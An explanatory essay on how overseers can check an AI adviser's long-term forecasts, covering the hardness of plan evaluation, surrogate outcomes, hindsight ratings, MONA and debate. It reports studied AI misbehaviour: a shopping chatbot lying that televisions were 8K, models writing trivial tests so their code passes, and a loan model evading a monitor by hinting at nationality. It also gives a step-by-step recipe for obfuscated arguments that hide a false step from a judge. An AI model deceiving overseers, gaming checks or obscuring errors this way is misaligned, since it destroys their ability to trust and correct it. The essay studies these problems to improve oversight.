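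| Description of the world | Is this plan likely enough to succeed? | Does a short plan exist that is likely enough to succeed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | Quick to answer | NP-complete |
| Compact | PP-complete | NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete |

"Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class. PP is a close relative of #P for yes-or-no questions. A typical PP question is whether more than half of all possible assignments satisfy a formula. NP<sup>PP</sup> contains the problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a PP computation. In the compact case, finding a good plan means guessing a plan and evaluating it, and the evaluation alone is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

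If NP<sup>PP</sup> is harder than PP, as theorists expect, then an overseer who is given a plan has less work to do than one who must find it, but checking the plan may still take far more computation than the overseer has.

An explanation can't always make a plan easy to evaluate. Suppose every plan likely enough to succeed came with a short argument for it that anyone could check quickly. Plan evaluation would then be in NP, and because it is PP-complete, so would everything else in PP. Few theorists believe that NP contains all of PP. If it doesn't, some plans are likely enough to succeed but have no short causal explanation that would let someone verify this quickly, however honest and clever the agent is.

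### What the worst cases leave open

A hardness result for a class of problems shows that no quick method works on all of them, but the bus forecast may not be one of the difficult ones. *Probabilistic Inference*, a chapter of an artificial intelligence textbook available online, notes that real networks often have structure that a good algorithm can exploit. If the effects on roads and the effects on the bus company's finances are connected at only a few points, the council can work out each part separately and then combine the results. More precisely, according to Kwisthout, exact inference is quick when each variable has few possible values and the network has low "treewidth", a measure of how tangled its connections are.

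Uncertainty in the links can also help. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a quick randomised method for inference in networks where no influence is too extreme. Suppose the bus company cuts services with probability 60% if it is short of money and 20% if it isn't. Being short of money only triples the probability. A link that moves the probability from 0.1% to 99.9% multiplies it by 999, and networks of such links can behave like the logical formulas that make inference hard. Huggins concludes that determinism is "the enemy". Kwisthout adds that the method needs the number of observed variables to be small. Still, social forecasts rarely contain nearly certain links, so this result is encouraging for a city council, though perhaps less so for someone checking software.

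The difficulty also depends on what kind of answer the overseer needs. To rate a proposal, the council may only need to know whether its chance of success is above 70% or below 50%, and may accept either answer in between. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (2019) finds that several common ways of relaxing the problem leave it hard, but that a gap between the two thresholds allows efficient decisions in practice, given a solver for NP problems. Early experiments cited by Littman and colleagues also suggested that random PP problems behave much like random NP problems, so methods that work well on NP might work on PP too.

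The agent has to add up the same effects as the overseer. If nobody can compute the total effect of the fare cut exactly, the adviser's figure of four minutes is an estimate too. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the agent knows more than the overseer. They do show that being able to check each link doesn't guarantee that the overseer can check the total quickly. An agent that gains from high ratings may also end up proposing actions whose totals are hard to check, in which case the average difficulty of checking ordinary proposals would be a poor guide to the difficulty of checking the agent's.

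### Proving a total by answering questions

The argument that some totals have no short proof applies to written explanations, but an overseer who can ask randomly chosen questions can do much better. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an exchange of this kind, called an interactive proof, that lets a powerful prover convince a weak checker of how many solutions a formula has.

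The two junctions are enough to show how it works. Write a, b and c for roadworks, a football match and rain, with 1 for "happens" and 0 for "doesn't". The expression x + y − xy equals 1 when x or y happens and 0 when neither does, so both junctions jam exactly when

P(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(b + c − bc)

equals 1. The prover claims that P adds up to 5 over the eight combinations. The checker could confirm that by hand here, but with 30 causes there would be over a billion combinations. Instead they proceed as follows:

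1. The prover adds up P over b and c and sends the result as a formula in a, which is a + 2. The checker tries a = 0 and a = 1, gets 2 and 3, and sees that they add up to 5.
2. The checker picks a random value for a, say 4. This has no meaning for roadworks, but the algebra still works. The formula gives 6, so the prover must now show that P adds up to 6 over b and c when a = 4. It sends (4 − 3b)(1 + b), which gives 4 and 2 at b = 0 and b = 1.
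3. The checker picks b = 3, where that formula gives −20. The prover sends −5(3 − 2c), which gives −15 and −5 at c = 0 and c = 1, and these add up to −20.
4. The checker picks c = 2, where the last formula gives 5. It now has a number for every variable, so it works out P(4, 3, 2) for itself. The answer is (−5) × (−1) = 5, and it accepts.

Now suppose that the prover claims a total of 6. The true formula, a + 2, would give it away at once, so it has to send a false one, such as 2a + 2, whose values of 2 and 4 do add up to 6. At a = 4 the false formula gives 10 where the truth is 6, and the prover has to defend a new false total in the next round. Eventually it reaches the number that the checker can compute. It escapes only if the checker happens to pick a value at which a false formula and the true one agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and the curves in this example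 at most twice. If the checker picks from a million values, a false claim survives all three rounds with a probability of at most four in a million. (The full protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers small.)

With 30 causes, the checker needs only 30 rounds, though the prover still has to compute the enormous sum. Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, which includes all the plan problems in the table above. So even when an overseer can't evaluate a plan alone, it could in principle check a sufficiently powerful agent's evaluation.

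This is a strong reply to the hardness results, but the two sides must first agree on a model and write it out exactly, and the agent must be able to compute the sum. An adviser that learned about commutes from other cities' records may have neither such a model nor the ability to do the computation. More importantly, the proof establishes only what follows from the model. If the council and the adviser agreed on a model containing only the first three paths in the fare table, the adviser could prove that the model predicts commutes 1.5 minutes shorter. But the model omits the service cuts, and commutes will be a minute longer once those begin.

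### Whether people notice a missing branch

The council can avoid that mistake only if somebody notices that a path is missing. A 1978 experiment suggests that people are bad at this, even after a warning. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed college students a fault tree, a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Each listed more detailed causes, and a seventh category read "All Other Problems". The students estimated how many of 100 imagined delays caused by a car failing to start belonged to each category.

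Other students saw a pruned tree with three of the main branches removed. Their instructions said that the categories shown "probably don't cover all possibilities". If these students had fully allowed for what was missing, they would have moved the missing branches' share of the delays into "All Other Problems". The researchers calculated what that category should have contained from the answers of people who saw the full tree. They then repeated the study with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues give these results:

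| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share that "other" should have had | Share they gave it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students who saw the full tree had assigned 7.8% to "other". Removing the starting, ignition and mischief branches left 39 percentage points to reassign. Only about 6 of them went to "other", and the rest went to the branches that were still visible. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

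In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. This result is more worrying for the council, because leaving out the service cuts could make it too confident that nothing will go wrong, as well as making it misjudge which effects matter most.

The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", against 16% for the students who saw the same pruned tree, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one, so the difference could easily be smaller or larger than it looks. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, supports the idea that expertise helps. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, though they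 still didn't fully adjust for the omissions.

The experiment differs from the council's situation in important ways. Participants divided up the causes of a familiar failure rather than predicting the effects of a new policy. Nobody asked them to look for missing branches, and their answers were judged against other participants' answers, not garage records. An overseer who has a week and whose job is to find what the adviser left out may well do better.

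How much better could depend on why people miss the branches. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that people don't think of causes that aren't on the page. If that is the problem, the council's staff should list the effects themselves before they read the adviser's story. Ambiguity means that people are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. Someone who sees no ignition branch might remember a faulty ignition switch but count it as a battery problem. Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. That would be the most awkward explanation for an overseer, because omissions would be hardest to notice when they came from an adviser whose past forecasts were good.

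## Outcomes that arrive too late to observe

An overseer who misses an omitted path often finds out eventually. If the bus company cuts services, the council will see commutes get longer and learn that the adviser's story was incomplete. But some effects take longer to appear than the overseer can wait.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of testing a new diet, which takes years, mostly spent waiting. Delay is a different problem from having too much to check. Hiring more staff would let the council test links faster, but it would still have to wait until 2036 to observe that year's commutes.

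Suppose the adviser makes one proposal a month, each with a forecast for ten years ahead. By the time the first forecast comes due, the council will have rated 120 proposals without comparing any prediction with its result. It won't have learned whether the adviser's stories about drivers are more reliable than its stories about company finances. If the adviser has been repeating the same mistake, the council will have had no chance to correct it.

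Training suffers even more: if the rewards took forty years to arrive, the second round would end after eighty.

The overseer therefore has to use something it can observe now: an early outcome, the agent's record on shorter-term forecasts, how well its forecasts agree with each other, or a simulated future.

### Using an early outcome in place of a late one

A surrogate is an early, measurable outcome used in place of a later one. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size instead of survival. The council could cut fares, count cars for three months and infer next year's commutes from the counts. The overseer then observes the early steps in the causal chain directly but still has to infer the later ones.

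Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out a method for making this inference from two sets of data. One is an experiment that measured only early outcomes. The other has both early and late outcomes, but no record of who received the treatment. The method has three steps:

1. In the second data set, estimate the average late outcome for people with each combination of early outcomes and background characteristics. This prediction is the surrogate index.
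2. Calculate the index for everybody in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

In the simplest case, this is one multiplication. If each extra point on a school test is associated with £200 more in yearly earnings, and smaller classes raise scores by three points, the estimated effect on earnings is £600 a year.

The answer is right if the experiment compared similar groups and two assumptions hold. The first, surrogacy, means that among people with the same early outcomes and background, knowing who was treated doesn't help predict the late outcome. This fails if, for example, smaller classes also improve social skills that raise earnings but don't show up in test scores. The second, comparability, means that early outcomes predict late ones in the same way in both data sets.

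Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients. In Riverside, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points, averaged over nine years. The researchers tried to estimate that figure using only early results from Riverside and data on 13,725 people at three other sites. Assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would last gave 11.7 points, almost twice the true figure. The surrogate index gave 6.1 points with six quarters of data but only 1.1 with one quarter, so it needed about eighteen months of results from Riverside rather than nine years.

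The researchers could tell that six quarters were enough because they had the other thirty to compare with. Someone who has only the two incomplete data sets can't test the assumptions. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy fails and the outcome can take any value, the data are consistent with an effect of any size, even if the other assumptions hold.

If the council can limit how badly surrogacy fails, it can also limit the error in its estimate. Suppose it can argue that, among commuters with the same early readings, the fare cut itself would change later commutes by at most one minute. Then the estimate is off by at most one minute, if the other assumptions hold. But the council can only set that limit by judging what its early readings miss.

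Across nine long-running trials in development economics, surrogate indices underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. Such an error might lead an overseer to undervalue a good policy, but sometimes a surrogate predicts an effect in the wrong direction.

### A better surrogate and more deaths

Suppose half of 1,000 heart patients have an irregular heartbeat. Over a year, 10% of those patients die, compared with 4% of the others. A drug reduces the number of patients with an irregular heartbeat from 500 to 100, but its toxicity adds five percentage points to every patient's risk of death.

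| | Irregular heartbeat | Regular heartbeat | Total deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the drug | 50 of 500 die | 20 of 500 die | 70 |
| With the drug, as forecast from heartbeats | 10 of 100 die | 36 of 900 die | 46 |
| With the drug, in fact | 15 of 100 die | 81 of 900 die | 96 |

The drug makes heartbeats more regular, and people with regular heartbeats are more likely to survive, whether or not they take the drug. Yet the drug kills 26 more people than it saves, a result known as the surrogate paradox.

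Something similar happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results Debra Echt and colleagues published in 1991. Doctors knew that frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning sign of sudden death, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The trial's doctors first tried drugs on each patient and continued only with patients whose extra beats a drug suppressed. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a matching placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 on the placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but there were 43 such deaths among patients on the drugs and 16 among those on the placebo.

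A checker going through the story link by link would have found strong evidence that the drugs suppressed extra beats, since the trial had confirmed this in the patients themselves. There was also good evidence that patients with fewer extra beats lived longer, but this was a correlation. The story depended on the causal claim that suppressing the beats with these drugs would extend patients' lives. An overseer can easily accept evidence for the correlation as evidence for the causal link.

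*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that the paradox can occur even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Suppose keen users of a website both click more and stay longer. Their keenness is a hidden common cause that makes clicks correlate with loyalty, even if extra clicks on poor material gradually put people off. In that case, a change that raises clicks can drive users away.

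### How often early results mislead

Online platforms have probably compared more early and late results than anyone else. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed at a workshop that an effect rarely changes direction between the short run and the long run. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Effects change size more often. A Pinterest feature raised daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later, and in a Pandora experiment the effects of more advertising could more than double between two months and a year.

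In two exceptions, the effect reversed over time. For a random group of users, Facebook switched off parts of its ranking system that held back clickbait and similar material. After a month these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's by three months.

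This is fairly good news for an overseer whose proposals resemble past ones and whose horizon is months. It is weaker evidence about outcomes decades away, and weaker still about an agent trained to raise the surrogate. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that learns from informative advertisements that clicks are correlated with purchases. If the company then judges a clickbait advertisement by its clicks, it will overrate the advertisement. An agent rewarded for clicks has a reason to find clickbait, so its proposals will not be representative of the actions for which clicks were a good guide. Adding other surrogates, such as time spent on the website, makes this kind of exploitation harder but doesn't prevent it.

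Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment. Even a few such experiments can show which surrogates have worked for a given kind of action. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of these results. The council could use such a library for fare cuts, but perhaps not for the first proposal of a new kind.

### Trusting a record on shorter forecasts

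The council could instead check the adviser's record on shorter forecasts. If the adviser has made 300 three-month forecasts, and about 80% of the events to which it gave an 80% chance have happened, the council may be inclined to believe the adviser's ten-year forecasts too. This assumes that whatever makes the adviser good at short forecasts also makes it good at long ones.

A long forecast can depend on things that hardly matter in a short one. Suppose the fare cut works for as long as the council keeps it, and each year there is a 5% chance the council drops it. An adviser that ignores this possibility will be right about 95% of the time at one year but only about 60% of the time at ten years (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.60), and its one-year record would not reveal the problem.

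Human forecasters become less accurate as they predict further ahead. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes Tetlock's long study of experts' political and economic predictions. The experts did best on questions one year ahead, and their accuracy approached chance at three to five years. But the decline depends on the subject. Tetlock and colleagues later examined forecasts of up to 25 years about things that change slowly. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The council might reasonably trust a twenty-year forecast of the city's population more than a two-year forecast of fuel prices.

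The council could also build a long-range record without waiting. The training method in *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses events whose outcomes are already known, removes from the input anything dated after the moment of prediction, and scores the forecast against what happened. The paper contrasts this with asking another AI model to judge the forecast, which would only reinterpret the information the forecaster already had, whereas an outcome adds new evidence. The council could similarly give the adviser a city's records up to 2014, ask what a fare cut would do by 2024, and score the answer today.

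This works only if the adviser didn't learn the answer in training, which is hard to ensure if it has read most of the internet. Old records also cover only actions that somebody took. They can show how well the adviser forecasts the results of familiar policies, but they are little help in judging its forecasts for a policy no city has tried. And a forecast of what happened in a city is easier to score than a forecast of what the fare cut caused, because nobody saw the same city without the cut.

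### Testing forecasts against one another

A checker can find some errors without observing the outcome. Suppose the adviser says there is a 30% chance that the bus company will cut services within a year, and a 20% chance that it will do so within two years. Any cut within one year is also a cut within two, so the numbers can't both be right.

One way to measure such an error is to imagine betting against it. Suppose the adviser buys and sells, at its own stated probabilities, tickets that pay £1 if an event happens. A bettor buys the two-year ticket for 20p and sells the one-year ticket for 30p, which leaves them 10p ahead. If the company cuts services in the first year, both tickets pay and the payments cancel out. If it first cuts them in the second year, the bettor collects another £1. If it makes no cuts in either year, neither ticket pays, so the bettor gains at least 10p whatever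 happens.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checks of this general kind in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), for tasks where people can't judge whether an answer is correct. They found that GPT-4 forecast sports records that would get better and then worse, which is impossible for a record. A strong chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. The researchers could recognise these errors without being better forecasters or chess players than the systems they tested.

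Paleka and colleagues developed the betting measure in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They generated sets of logically related questions, measured how inconsistent AI forecasters' answers were, and compared this with the forecasters' Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, so consistency gives some indication of accuracy before any outcome is known. They also released questions that resolve in 2028, for testing forecasters over a longer period.

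The council could apply the same idea to the stated consequence by asking separately about drivers and everyone else. If the adviser predicts that the 78% of commuters who drive will save three minutes and the rest will save nothing, the average saving is 2.3 minutes, which contradicts its forecast of four.

A forecast can pass these consistency tests and still be false. The adviser might take all its answers from one detailed model of a city in which bus companies never run short of money. Those answers would be perfectly consistent, but they would all miss the service cuts. Rewarding an agent for consistency could weaken or even remove the link between consistency and accuracy, because the agent could score well by changing its correct forecasts to match its mistakes.

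### Foresight ratings and hindsight ratings

Everything so far is meant to help with a foresight rating, which the overseer gives before seeing the action's effects. The overseer gives a hindsight rating after seeing them. Companies that train chatbots on human ratings usually collect them during or just after a conversation. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that such ratings can be incomplete or misleading when the output's consequences come later.

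Delay also gives the agent something to exploit. If people rate advice by how well they expect it to turn out, the agent can earn high ratings by making them too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, while a simulated customer, played by another language model, could see only part of this information and had a requirement such as an 8K television. The researchers scored the result with a measure of true utility:

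- Buying nothing scored 0.
- Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1.
- Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1.

When the researchers trained a small model, Llama-2-7B, on ratings given straight after the conversation, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true utility was −0.71. It had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

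In the proposed remedy, hindsight simulation, a language model simulates what would probably happen after the customer's decision, such as the new television turning out not to be 8K. The evaluator sees this simulated outcome before rating the conversation. With this change, the average rating fell to 0.41 but true utility rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from another model, Llama-3-8B, trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the model from 1 to 5, once after deciding whether to buy and again after the buyers learned whether the product met their requirement.

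| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the study, people rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. Their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with its true utility. These early ratings were therefore close to useless, even though the outcome was very simple and only minutes away.

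### What a simulated future can replace

In hindsight simulation, the simulator makes the forecast instead of the evaluator. The forecast was easy in the shop example because the main question was whether a product had a particular feature. For the fare cut, the simulator would have to predict how drivers, bus riders and the bus company will behave, which the council couldn't do.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be perfect, because the agent can't influence its errors. The simulator works out the outcome without seeing what the chatbot told the customer, so a false claim about a television can't make the simulated television better. In one test, they used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator. It predicted outcomes less accurately than the larger model, but true utility was still positive, at 0.12 compared with 0.18.

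This removes the reward for false promises about the outcome, but an agent can still learn which actions the simulator overrates. If the simulator leaves out service cuts, fare cuts will keep doing well in simulation, and training will favour them even if the adviser describes them honestly.

The simulation also has to run far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that a rating based on N simulated steps approaches the ideal one as N grows. The value left out of the simulation is at most γ<sup>N+1</sup> × R / (1 − γ), where R is the range of possible rewards per step and γ, a number below 1, is how much a reward one step later counts relative to one now. This limit shrinks quickly as N grows for a shopper who cares mostly about the next few weeks. The guarantee is weakest for overseers who care about the distant future. An overseer who counts each year as 99% as important as the one before,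 and simulates ten years, could still miss about 90% of the value at stake.

Judging a decision by its outcome can be unfair, even with perfect hindsight. If a recession empties the buses a year after the fare cut, the result may be poor although nobody could have foreseen the recession. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) argues that training on outcomes alone conflates what happened with whether the agent could have anticipated it when it acted. Good and bad luck should roughly average out over thousands of actions, but they may not over a few slow outcomes. The overseer may then need the agent's original forecast to tell a bad decision from an unlucky one.

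Simulations could help with foresight ratings too. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes that people explore several simulated futures before they approve an agent's action. When they approve steps one by one without simulations, they have to imagine the long-term effects themselves. The paper doesn't report a trial of whether the simulations improve people's decisions. They would at least let the council see a future in which the bus company runs out of money, provided that the simulator can produce one.

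### Approval that ignores outcomes

In MONA, by contrast, the agent learns only from the immediate reward and the overseer's forecast, never from what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in the grid world with the camera and on two tasks that Gemini 1.5 Flash performed in two steps.

In one task, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The overseer scored the test cases for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its programs passed these easily but failed a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA received less measured reward, but its programs did better on the good tests.

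In the other task, the loan application, the model had to remove the applicant's nationality before making a decision. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored better than it could have without using nationality, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged anything. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

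The overseer needed very little foresight in these tests. In the loan task, its approval of the rewritten application depended on little more than whether nationality was mentioned, and the second step was scored immediately on whether the loan decision was correct. But a council considering a project whose benefits are twenty years away has almost no immediate reward to use, so the agent has to learn nearly everything about the project's value from the council's forecast.

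Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve that forecast by finishing the task and seeing what happened. They passed each rewritten loan application to a fixed copy of the model and based their approval on whether the copy's decision was correct. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the copy responded to the hints. The cheating returned even though the agent was still looking only one step ahead.

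Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including Liang and colleagues' method. Hindsight simulation targets false hopes raised in a single conversation, which MONA doesn't prevent, but hindsight feedback can reward multi-step schemes. For future systems much more capable than people, Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to use foresight ratings and deal with persuasion by other means.

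That advice again requires the overseer to predict outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In one of the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it can see how it would complete the plan itself. At the other extreme, the overseer carries out the whole plan in the real world and scores the result. This requires no foresight, but it is ordinary reinforcement learning again and gives no protection. Safer methods therefore require more foresight from the overseer.

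Training a model to supply the foresight doesn't fully solve this problem. For the camera grid world, Heath trained one classifier to predict the probability that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, and another to predict the probability that it belonged to cheating. The learned approval was the difference between the two probabilities. Heath could train these classifiers because episodes in the grid world are short and it is easy to tell which ones involved cheating. An overseer that must wait decades for outcomes has no labelled examples of the actions that worry it most.

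Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. The council could do this by approving the fare cut for one year and then deciding again. It couldn't do the same with a tram line, because most of the money is spent before the first passenger boards.

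## Long explanations whose error nobody can locate

The causal story for a tram line would have many more links than the four behind the fare cut. The contractor has to move the water pipes on schedule, the trams have to arrive, the shops along the route have to survive the roadworks, and so on. Suppose the adviser lists fifty links, each 99% likely to hold if all the earlier ones do. A councillor who looks at any one of them will find little to object to, but the chance that all fifty hold is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%.

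An honest adviser has this problem too, but a dishonest one can also use a story's length to hide a mistake. If exactly one step in a 1,000-step story is false, and the council checks 20 steps at random and judges each correctly, it will find the false one 2% of the time. It would have to check 900 steps to find it 90% of the time.

A single error invalidates an explanation that needs every step to be true, but some explanations can tolerate many errors. If a forecast rests on 1,000 pieces of evidence and holds unless more than 100 of them are wrong, then a false forecast must contain more than 100 errors, and checking 20 pieces at random will find at least one error about 88% of the time.

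Debate was supposed to make even the fragile explanations checkable, because an AI opponent would point the judge to the false step instead of leaving the judge to check steps at random. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge would have to read. One debater writes out the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to an alleged error. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn the location and three more to check the step. But this result assumes all-powerful debaters, and an opponent that can't find the error can't point the judge to it.

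### Debates about physics

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people played the debaters. The debaters argued over physics problems about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, before judges who knew less physics. The researchers chose judges who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

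Dishonest debaters had many tricks, and the researchers found rules to counter most of them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent question one of the speaker's teammates who had seen the debate only up to that statement. Another trick was to make claims that were each true but misleading together, so they let the opponent challenge whether the claims supported the answer, as well as whether each was true.

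The researchers found no rule against obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for making one:

1. Take the answer you have to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the sub-claim would help your case if the judge accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say it.
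4. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that your answer follows from it.
5. Defend those arguments in the same way, as many times as necessary.

At each stage, the debater ends up either defending something true or with another useful falsehood to build on.

Formal logic gives an exact version. Suppose the adviser knows that a tram won't shorten commutes but wants to argue that it will, and nobody knows whether the city will keep growing. The adviser makes two statements: "the city will keep growing" and "if the city keeps growing, the tram will shorten commutes". In logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the second statement is false if the city keeps growing, and the first is false if it doesn't. Exactly one is false, and someone who can't predict the city's growth can't say which. The adviser can support each statement with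 another pair built the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, still with only one false, and 20 random checks will again find it about 2% of the time.

This trick works less well on a causal explanation. The if-then statement then describes what a tram does in a growing city, and an engineer may be able to reject it without knowing whether this city will grow. However, the physics debaters could hide a mistake without an exact construction, by making enough plausible, uncertain claims that nobody could tell where it was.

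Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. An honest debater can prove that it isn't prime with a test that doesn't find its factors. In a slightly tidied version of the example, the dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. One of these claims must be false, since the smaller of the two secret primes can't be larger than that square root. But an opponent who could always tell which claim was false could find that prime by repeatedly narrowing the range, and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to factor numbers like this.

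Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that errors in the proof would be fairly easy to find, so failing to find one is good evidence for the proof. Factors are extremely hard to find, so failing to find one is poor evidence that none exists. The physics arguments are more worrying because they had no such obvious warning sign.

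### Why an honest story can look the same

A judge can't reject every long argument whose opponent says "there must be a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest opponent can say that about a sound argument too. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is unlikely, and another who thinks one is likely but can't point to it. The judge checks a few steps, and they are all correct.

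An honest explanation may be no shorter than a dishonest one, because the expert's real reason for the conclusion may depend on concepts and experience that the judge lacks. A transport engineer who has worked on forty tram lines may be justifiably 90% confident about the next one, yet be unable to write an argument that reaches 90% in steps a councillor could check. The attempt could easily produce a long explanation that fails if almost any step is wrong.

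The honest physics debaters had this difficulty. Two of their arguments had reached about 30 statements each when less than half written out. By then, the honest and dishonest answers to individual questions were no further apart than 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small physics question, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

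A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this suspicious kind. But an expert's suspicion may be just a feeling, gained from solving many problems, that an approach will get messy. Such a feeling can be reliable but very hard to defend step by step.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless they have many flaws. They believe that many important decisions aren't supported by such arguments. Their evidence for obfuscation comes from one kind of problem, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors, so it is unclear how often obfuscation would work on forecasts. But it requires uncertain sub-claims, and a forecast about a tram line has many of them.

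### Asking for every step

One way to prevent obfuscation is to make the defender write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post on the theory of debate, explains that this works because both debaters can predict what a person would say about each step. The opponent can therefore find the false step and show it to the judge, who has to check only that one.

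However, the written argument may be impossibly long. An AI might answer a question quickly with a rule of thumb learned in training, while a full justification could be as long as the training data. The AI could write a brief argument and expand only the step that its opponent challenges, but the opponent would then have to choose a step before seeing the details, which brings back the problem of locating the error.

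The post also describes a way for the opponent to expose a bluff. In the factoring example, the opponent can choose two primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of the defender whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently gives the wrong answer, the defender has been claiming knowledge it doesn't have. But a commenter pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know", and for some problems nobody can make realistic test cases with known answers. For a tram line, the test cases would have to be very similar cities whose results the council already knew.

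### Doubting an argument without finding its flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require the opponent to find the error. First published in 2025, their method has a prover, which defends an answer, and an estimator, which only states probabilities. The prover has to show that those probabilities are wrong. For the tram line, the debate would go as follows:

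1. The prover claims that the tram will shorten commutes. The estimator says how likely this is, for example 20%.
2. The prover says whether that figure is too low, too high or about right, and lists sub-claims that would settle the question.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together. These imply a new probability for the main claim.
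4. The prover's score depends on the change. If it said "too low" and the new figure is 50%, it gains 0.3 points. If the new figure is 10%, it loses 0.1.
5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the two repeat the process on that.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the prover scores by how far the estimator's last figure was from the person's answer.

As in ordinary debate, the game is zero-sum. Later rounds count for more, so an estimator that gives false probabilities early and is caught later loses more than it gained. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average when the estimator's first probability agrees more closely with the prover's answer.

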